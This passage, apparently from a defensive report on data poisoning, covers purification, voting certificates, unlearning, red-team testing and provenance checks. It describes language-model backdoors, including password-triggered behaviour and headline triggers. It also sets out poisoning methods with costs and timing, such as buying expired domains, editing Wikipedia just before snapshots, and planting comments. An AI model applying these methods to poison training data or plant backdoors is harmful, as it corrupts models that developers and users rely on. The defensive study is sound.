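Cleaning a picture doesn't correct a false caption. A cleaned picture of a cat with the caption "dog" still teaches the model the wrong thing, so the company training the model needs to correct the label too. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) do this in *DataElixir* by checking whether the predicted label changes as they purify a picture, then using a model trained on trustworthy data to assign new labels. They report that this worked against nine common backdoor attacks with little loss of accuracy. Correcting labels is easier with ten fixed labels than with free-form captions, which may have no single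 right answer.

Visible triggers are harder to remove. With enough noise, a diffusion model can erase a small patch in the corner of a picture. But a trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, and a program that removes sunglasses will also remove a lot of legitimate content.

Text has no equivalent of the faint layer of pixels that can be cleaned from an image. The poison that favoured Boeing or Airbus carried its misleading message in the meaning of the text. The closest equivalent to purification is paraphrasing, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack based on the way a model can pick up a trait from another model's unrelated output. The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. According to Draganov and colleagues,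 even a company that knows exactly how they placed the poison can't filter it out. They also used the attack to plant behaviour that appears only after a password. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

The computing time needed for cleaning depends mostly on the number of steps. Suppose that one pass through a cleaning network takes a tenth of a second for a normal-sized picture, which is a moderate guess. Cleaning 600 million pictures on a graphics card would then take about 17,000 hours with a one-step method and 1.25 million hours with a 75-step method. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours, as Shan and colleagues note, so the one-step method would add about a tenth to the training time, and the 75-step method would take about eight times as long as the training itself. Noisy upscaling, at 217 seconds per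 picture, would take 36 million hours.

A company could use the energy score to choose which pictures to clean, as Bhat and colleagues suggest. Cleaning the highest-scoring tenth in 75 steps would take 125,000 hours, plus the time to score everything. But like the filter, this would miss any poison with a low score.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Filters and purifiers both depend on what the poison looks like. A different approach is to limit how much a few items can do, whatever they contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. Which part a picture goes into depends only on the picture itself, so adding a poisoned picture changes one part and therefore one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier switches its vote from the right answer to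 the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The number of added or removed pictures that can't change the result is

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ is the number for a rival class $c'$. Ties go to the class with the lower index, so $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mean rounding down.

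Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 for "dog", 18 for "cat" and 2 for "horse", and "cat" wins ties. The formula gives $(30-18-1)/2=5.5$, rounded down to 5. Five poisoned pictures could at worst leave "dog" ahead by 25 votes to 23, and a sixth could tie the vote at 24 each, which "cat" wins. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, since it removes one picture and adds another.

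The guarantee also applies when the dataset already contains poisoned pictures. If there are five or fewer, the classifiers would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that adding the trigger to a picture wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

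The drawback is that each classifier gets very little data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 classifiers had a combined accuracy of 95.9%. For at least half of the test pictures, the answer was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to 448 training pictures were added or removed. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, 50 classifiers trained on about 1,000 photographs each had a combined accuracy of 70.2%, compared with about 95% for a single classifier trained on everything. The guarantee covered only 9 changes. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee fell to 5 changes.

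The purification tests poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 pictures. Since $k$ classifiers can guarantee protection against at most about $k/2$ changes, covering 500 added pictures would take at least 1,000 classifiers, each trained on 50 pictures. Levine and Feizi tried 1,000 and got 44.5% accuracy. So for ordinary photographs, this defence is proven only against a tiny attack, while purification has worked well in tests against a much larger one but has no proof.

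Voting is an even worse fit for image generators. A program can count how many classifiers answer "dog", but 200 generators asked for a dog will draw 200 different pictures, which can't be tallied in the same way. Language models can vote by each choosing the next token.

### Guarantees for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models. Its main idea is that a changed answer matters less than a harmful one. If 200 of 500 models vote for word A, 190 for B and 110 for C, changing five or six training examples could make B win. But making a harmful word D win, when it starts with no votes, takes about 130 changed examples. D must beat every rival, so the attacker has to bring both A and B down to about 130 votes.

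The researchers tested this on models that choose which software tool to use for a task. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 sets of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models choose a different valid tool, close to the theoretical limit of 250. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning.

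This trade-off is much better than on CIFAR-10, presumably because each model starts with what it learned in pretraining and needs only a few examples of the new task. The main gap in the guarantee is that it covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start as copies of the same base model, so poison in that model's training data could affect every vote at once.

It is also slow. Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel could cut the time back to 0.3 seconds, but a company would have to pay for enough hardware to run 500 models at once. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

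The guarantees are weaker for longer text. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and trained models on them to give helpful and harmless answers. The basic voting method guaranteed that an average of about six tokens in an answer would stay the same if one example was changed. With nine changed examples, the average was less than one token.

In practice, voting protected the models well beyond what the proof covers. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that poisons 10% of the preference data, far too much for the proof to guarantee anything with 20 models. The attack's success rate against single models varied a lot, reaching 48.9% in the worst case, but it never exceeded 5.73% against the vote. But the attack was designed for single models. Someone who knew about the vote could try to design poison that affects most of the parts, and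 10% of the data would be more than enough to spread across them.

### Repairing a poisoned model

If a company discovers poison after training, it can remove the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch. That is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model "unlearn" particular items. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on image classifiers and language models. They made the task easier by supplying each method with an exact list of the poisoned items, and limited it to a tenth of the computing used for the original training.

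No other method worked as well as retraining against every kind of poison. Continued training on the clean data was good at repairing general damage. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures had reduced a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.6%. Continued training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But it usually failed to remove targeted errors. The model's overall accuracy still looked fine, so a company that checked only that would think the repair had worked.

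Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison is hard to undo because it moves a model's parameters further than ordinary data does, which takes more steps to reverse, and in a direction that clean data hardly affects. They tested both ideas on much simpler models, so the explanation is tentative. But it fits the finding that adding clean text does little to weaken backdoors in language models.

Other results are just as mixed. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the company has identified the poison, found that success varies greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method kept the model accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not when unlearning 5,000. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language-model backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the training period. Fine-tuning on clean examples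 removed it completely, but the review warns that this doesn't work on every poison.

A company is unlikely to know about every poisoned item, and then even retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which someone had manipulated 1% of the training data. Removing 80% of the manipulated items and retraining from scratch wasn't enough to remove the damage. As with detection, the fifth of the poison that remains can be enough to cause harm.

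Unlearning can work better than retraining when only some of the poisoned items have been found. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parameters that matter much more for the poisoned items than for the rest of the data. It removed a simple backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned items. This probably works because every item with the same trigger relies on the same few parameters, so a sample of the items is enough to locate them. Retraining lets the model learn the trigger again from the items that nobody found. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The effect of a poison like Nightshade's, which changes what a common word means to the model, may not be confined to a few parameters.

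### How to test a defence

Shan and colleagues observe that stronger attacks, designed with a particular defence in mind, often get past existing defences. *ECLIPSE* (2024), which presents another purification method, makes the same criticism of earlier ones. Its designers tested it against an attack meant to defeat it, but they made that attack themselves. The Glaze team's own tests of its style cloak missed noisy upscaling, which suggests that testing by a defence's designers isn't enough.

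A company should therefore finalise its defence first, then have people who know how it works, but didn't build it, design poison against it. If the company instead adjusts a filter to catch known poison, the test shows only that the filter can catch that poison, and a hostile poisoner will use something else. This applies even though, in practice, a company can choose its filter after collecting the data.

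A reasonable test would go like this:

1. The company writes down the whole defence, including its thresholds, and what would count as a failure.
2. An outside team gets a copy, with enough time and computing to design new poison and to discard what doesn't work.
3. The company applies the defence to data containing that poison and trains a model on the result. It also trains one on clean data that has been through the same defence, to separate the effect of leftover poison from any damage done by cleaning.
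4. The outside team measures the attack's success with prompts or pictures that neither side used while preparing.

Keeping the filter secret can still help, since a poisoner who doesn't have it can't check images against it. But the test shouldn't depend on secrecy, because a company can't tell when a copy has leaked, and a poisoner may be able to build a similar filter from published research.

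The partition-and-vote guarantee is an exception, because its proof already covers every attacker who stays within the limit. Tests should instead check whether real attackers would stay within it, since a guarantee that covers nine images does not hold against someone who places 40,000.

For the other defences, the most useful result would be the number of poisoned items the outside team needed with and without the defence, because a detection rate describes only the poison in the test set. If the team needs 100 images without a filter and 150 with it, the filter isn't worth losing 60 million clean pictures, even if it detected older poison well. If the team needs a million images with the filter, a poisoner would have to control a noticeable part of the web.

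## Provenance for training data: watermarks, signatures and file hashes

Filters, purifiers and voting all deal with poison that has already reached the training set. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and whether it has changed, can keep some poison out even when no one knows what it looks like. Watermarks, signatures and file hashes are all provenance checks, but each has to withstand a different adversary.

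| What someone wants to know | Method | Who might try to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Has this file changed? | A hash, a kind of digital fingerprint | Someone who gains control of a website that the dataset links to |
| Who made it? | A signed record attached to the file | Someone who posts pictures with a false name or history |
| Did someone train this model on it? | A hidden mark that shows up in what the model generates | The person or company that trained the model |

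A company that checks hashes or signatures on its own training data wants the check to work, but someone who trained a model on an artist's pictures without permission would rather destroy the evidence. A mark hidden in those pictures therefore has to survive the trainer's attempts to remove it.

### Buying expired domains

Large image datasets are usually published as lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the pictures from the websites themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after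 that gets the new pictures with the old captions. The paper calls this split-view poisoning.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" identifies expired domains and prices each one. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60 a year, or nearly 700 pictures per dollar. The figures here cover only some of the datasets in the paper. The shares for $1,000 are minimums, and the paper's text gives slightly higher ones.

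| Dataset | Links | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | File hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | Only a kind that tolerates small changes |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| OBELISC | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | None |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
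| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, but most download tools ignored them |

Older datasets have more dead links, but new ones have some too. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some died in that time. On the day it was released, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of the dataset for $1,000.

The buyer can't change the captions, but can read them and choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by swapping 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training an image-recognition model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

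Both attacks need little poison because they only change how a model treats one picture. Nightshade needs more because it changes what a common word means to the model. If the model is learning the word from scratch, the attack takes poisoned images equal to about 2% of the related clean images. A typical subject in LAION-400M wouldn't have that many pictures on expired domains, but a niche subject might if a single defunct website hosted a large share of its pictures.

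The attack looks practical, but nobody seems to have carried it out. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each dataset and in six months counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned an error message instead of pictures. They then looked for domains that had both changed owners and started serving different pictures. They found one in CC3M, which showed advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. But about 4 million of LAION-400M's domains had at least one changed picture, and they inspected only a few thousand. Their search could also have missed a cloaked copy of the original picture, because it detected changes by comparing CLIP features, and Nightshade's changes mostly don't affect caption-matching models like CLIP.

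### Editing just before a snapshot

Other datasets contain copies of the content made at set times. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month, and developers train on these copies instead of the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the page first, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently.

The program works through the articles in the same order and at about the same speed each time, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article:

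$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is when the current run starts, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is when the previous one started, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is when the previous run reached article $i$. If the previous run reached an article after five hours, the current one probably will too. Carlini and colleagues' predictions were mostly within about half an hour of their best estimate of the true time. After allowing for edits that come too late or that volunteers undo too soon, they estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They didn't edit any articles themselves, and the real figure would be lower because Wikipedia would block accounts that tried this on a large scale.

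Copying the articles in random order would make the time at which each one is copied unpredictable. If volunteers take 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit and the copying takes 24 hours, about 90% of bad edits made at random times would miss the copy. Waiting before finalising the copy also works. Volunteers would have undone 90% of the bad edits after one day, compared with 50% after five minutes.

At least one image dataset already uses a delay to screen its images. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week gap between listing pictures on Wikimedia Commons and downloading them, so that the site's volunteers can remove bad ones first. That should stop vandalism, but volunteers can't be expected to notice that an image has been cloaked.

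### What a file hash catches

The fix for expired domains is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture with its address. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. The download program hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. Someone who buys the domain can then remove pictures from the dataset but can't replace them.

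The check also rejects pictures that a website has resized, cropped or saved again, because this changes their bytes too. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as before. The check would catch every swapped picture, but if all the other changes were harmless, its false-positive rate would be 62%.

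COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. Checking pictures against these hashes would keep most of the resized ones, but an attacker can make a different picture with the same hash. A poisoner with a cloaking tool might not need to do that, since cloaking makes the kind of small change that these hashes are meant to ignore.

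Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with exact hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three others came out after the first version of the study and still had no hashes when it was revised. The researchers added hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to turn it on. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

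LAION (2024) describes the image hashes for its datasets as MD5 rather than SHA-256. MD5 is an older function, and people can make two different files with the same MD5 hash. This could help someone who owned a website from the start and prepared a harmless picture and a poisoned one with matching hashes. It doesn't help someone who buys an expired domain, because they would have to match a file that already exists.

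A dataset can avoid relying on external links by hosting its own copies of images. Meyer and colleagues do this with 12.4 million pictures, which are all in the public domain or under a licence that waives copyright. Most larger datasets can't do the same, and this one is only about 0.2% of the size of LAION-5B.

Hashes of the pictures also don't protect the captions, or the list itself. Carlini and colleagues assume that whoever publishes the list is honest and that nobody has broken into their systems. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a way to protect the whole of an audio dataset, labels included, with one number. It starts by computing a hash for each item:

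$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{id}_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,h_i^{\text{wav}}\,\|\,h_i^{\text{feat}}\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining end to end, here the item's identifier, its label $y_i$, and the hashes of its sound file and of the features computed from it. The program then combines the items' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Changing any label or file changes that final hash, so the model trainer can check it before loading the data and stop if it is wrong. Showing that one item belongs to the dataset takes only about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or 33 for a dataset of 5.5 billion items.

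Signatures and file hashes protect against an employee or intruder who tampers with the data between collection and training. They need a record of which dataset went into which model, and common tools don't provide one. *TAIBOM* (2025) notes that SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing a program's components, can store file hashes but have no systematic way to track versions of a dataset.

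In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from other countries published guidance on securing training data. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance warns about expired domains and timed edits, and recommends hashes and provenance tracking.

### Poison that was there from the start

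A matching hash shows only that an image is the one someone recorded earlier. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child abuse. LAION compared the hashes it had computed that March with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links. Before the removal, anyone who downloaded one of the original files and checked its hash would have found a match.

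The hashes did make the clean-up easier, because LAION could find the files without opening them. A company could remove known poison the same way, but a poisoner can avoid a list of known hashes by changing one pixel. The date of the hashes matters too. LAION-5B came out in 2022, so unless LAION worked from copies it had saved earlier, the hashes would match anything that someone swapped in before March 2023.

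The same limit applies to text. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker could get text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Of 181,857 pages in the Common Crawl archive, 3.4% had comments. They put their own text in place of the comments in saved copies of the pages, and 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages where it survived, 5.5% passed the usual filters. Multiplying the three gives the share of pages that could carry such a comment into a training set:

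$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

That is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training set. To get 250 poisoned documents through, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 pages with comments. The estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, but logins and moderators would stop some attempts. A comment that gets through is already on the page when the crawler first records it, so the page's hash will still match.

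Deliberately bad text has already reached training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of three tools that people use against AI crawlers: Poison Fountain and two programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page had also reached FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models. In their test, a public filter for selecting training code accepted 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain and 95.0% of ordinary code. About two thirds of the poisoned samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic. The documents they found are a tiny part of Common Crawl, and the study doesn't show that they affected a model.

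### Signed records

The main standard for recording who made a picture comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard attaches a record of how the picture was made or edited. The record includes a hash of the picture's data and is signed with a secret key. Other software checks the record by verifying the signature, looking up who issued the signer's certificate, and recomputing the hash to see whether it matches.

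A missing provenance record is almost no evidence about a picture, because most pictures never had one and many websites strip metadata from the pictures they publish. Taking a screenshot removes it too. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, reports on checks of images from a range of websites, many of them news sites. By 1 July 2026, IPTC had found a record in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). One of the 15 records no longer matched its picture, which usually means that a delivery network had recompressed the file.

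Four of the 15 pictures came from IPTC's own website. Six had OpenAI's signature, three had Adobe's and two had Canva's. None had a camera maker's signature, so in this small sample the records mostly identified pictures that people had generated or edited with software.

The standard's supporters describe much faster progress. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members, along with support in Google's Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. These figures count organisations and products, but a product can support the standard without signing most of its pictures. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added a record only to pictures with AI edits and left ordinary photos unsigned.

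A company could train only on signed pictures. If 0.22% of a five-billion-image dataset had provenance records, that would leave 11 million pictures. Going by IPTC's sample, about 40% of those would have OpenAI's signature, and a company that wants real photographs would have to discard them too.

A valid signature doesn't show that a picture is safe to train on. C2PA's implementation guidance describes the entries in a record as statements that someone makes about the file. The signature shows who made the statements and that the file hasn't changed since. An artist can run a picture through Nightshade and then validly sign it, and so can a hostile poisoner with a certificate.

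Signatures would be more useful for limiting and tracing poison than for recognising it. If a company accepted at most ten pictures of any one subject from each signer, someone who needed 100 poisoned pictures of dogs would need ten identities. Once the company found one poisoned picture, it could remove everything else from the same signer. That would help because repairing a poisoned model often fails when nobody knows which other items are bad. Both measures depend on certificates being hard to get in bulk and on enough honest people signing their pictures.

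C2PA records can also cover whole datasets. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to sign datasets and models so that others can detect tampering. A public software library can write a record that links a model to the hash of its training data. Neither is evidence that any large developer checks such records before training.

### Marks that should show up in a model's output

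Neither a hash nor a signature can show that someone trained a model on a picture, because the finished model doesn't contain the file. SIREN, a 2025 method, marks an artist's pictures with a faint pattern that a model is meant to learn along with the style. If the pattern appears in the model's output, the artist has evidence that someone trained the model on those pictures. The pattern is technically another clean-label poison, but it is meant to be harmless.

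Pleimling and colleagues tested whether ordinary image editors would remove SIREN's mark. They put the mark on 819 pictures of Pokémon characters, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them, and generated 1,000 new pictures. SIREN's detector traced every one to the marked training set, at a threshold meant to make false matches extremely rare. When they cleaned the marked pictures with the editor FLUX before training, the detector traced only 1.6% of the output.

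The researchers also tested two watermarks that don't depend on training. PRC spreads a pattern through the latent while a generator makes a picture, so that people can later tell the picture came from that generator. VINE marks finished pictures with the kind of broad, gradual pattern they recommend for future cloaks. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector still found the mark.

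| Mark | Before | After cleaning with FLUX | After cropping 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, in output of the trained model | 1.000 | 0.016 | not tested |
| PRC, in generated pictures | 1.000 | 0.258 | not tested |
| VINE, in finished pictures | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.066 |

VINE did far better than the others against the editor but failed when the picture was cropped by 0.7%. On a picture 512 pixels wide, that removes a border only one or two pixels wide, which anyone could do by accident. Pleimling and colleagues tried cropping because they had noticed that VINE's changes were concentrated at the edges. They still think broad patterns are a good idea and blame the way VINE produces them.

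These results slightly favour the person removing the marks, because for each test the researchers tried eight pairs of prompts and reported the pair that worked best, which someone without the detector couldn't identify. But the gap between 1.000 and 0.016 is large, and other editors did about as well. Stable Diffusion 3 reduced SIREN's figure to 0.001, though it changed the pictures more. For PRC, applying GPT-4o to the pictures that FLUX had failed to clean reduced the combined figure to 0.060.

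An ordinary editor removed SIREN's pattern before fine-tuning, even though the pattern was designed to survive fine-tuning. This is bad news for artists but mildly good news for a company worried about poisoning. However, a hostile poisoner could use a stronger pattern, because SIREN's has to stay hard to see.

### Inside the picture or outside it

A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives a screenshot or a website that strips out metadata. A hash or signed record is separate, so someone can lose or delete it without changing the picture. Someone who tries to erase a watermark usually can, as the tests above show, but forging a signature is impractical without the secret key.

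The protection a record or watermark gives depends on whether the adversary gains by removing it or by faking it. If a company accepts only pictures with valid records, stripping the records doesn't help an attacker, because the company rejects pictures without them. If it accepts everything except pictures with a certain watermark, anyone can get a picture accepted by erasing the watermark. An artist who relies on a watermark to prove that someone trained on their work has the same problem, since the trainer only has to erase it.

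Some systems combine watermarks and signatures by putting a watermark in the picture that software can use to look up a signed record stored elsewhere. If a website strips the record from the file, software can still find the stored copy. This helps against careless handling, but someone who wants to break the link can erase the watermark with an image editor.

### Opt-outs and EU law

Artists can also state their wishes in a form that software can read. CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* defines an entry for C2PA records that marks a file as allowed, not allowed or constrained for uses such as training a generative model. Website owners can put similar requests in a file called robots.txt, but Carlini and colleagues note that the programs that download image datasets ignore it. Owners can also block crawlers outright, which doesn't rely on the crawler obeying a request. By July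 2025, more than a million customers of the network company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Under EU copyright law, companies may copy works for commercial data mining only if they respect the owners' opt-outs, as Meyer and colleagues explain. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of the content they trained on.

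Opt-out rules protect copyright owners but do little for security. A hostile poisoner wants companies to use the poisoned pictures, so they will mark them as allowed or leave them unmarked. Respecting opt-outs can even slightly raise the poisoned share of a dataset, because it removes clean pictures. Meyer and colleagues cite a check that found 25.4% of the links in CC3M on an opt-out list run by Spawning, their own organisation. If a company removed those pictures but none of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share would rise by about a third. But artists who cloak their work probably opt out more often than others, so respecting opt-outs would also remove some cloaked pictures.

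The public summary doesn't list individual files, so nobody can use it to check whether a picture has changed. But preparing it gives companies a reason to record where their data came from, and they would need those records to find related items after discovering poisoned data. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, explicitly mention data poisoning. They require measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate, but they don't require hashes or signatures.
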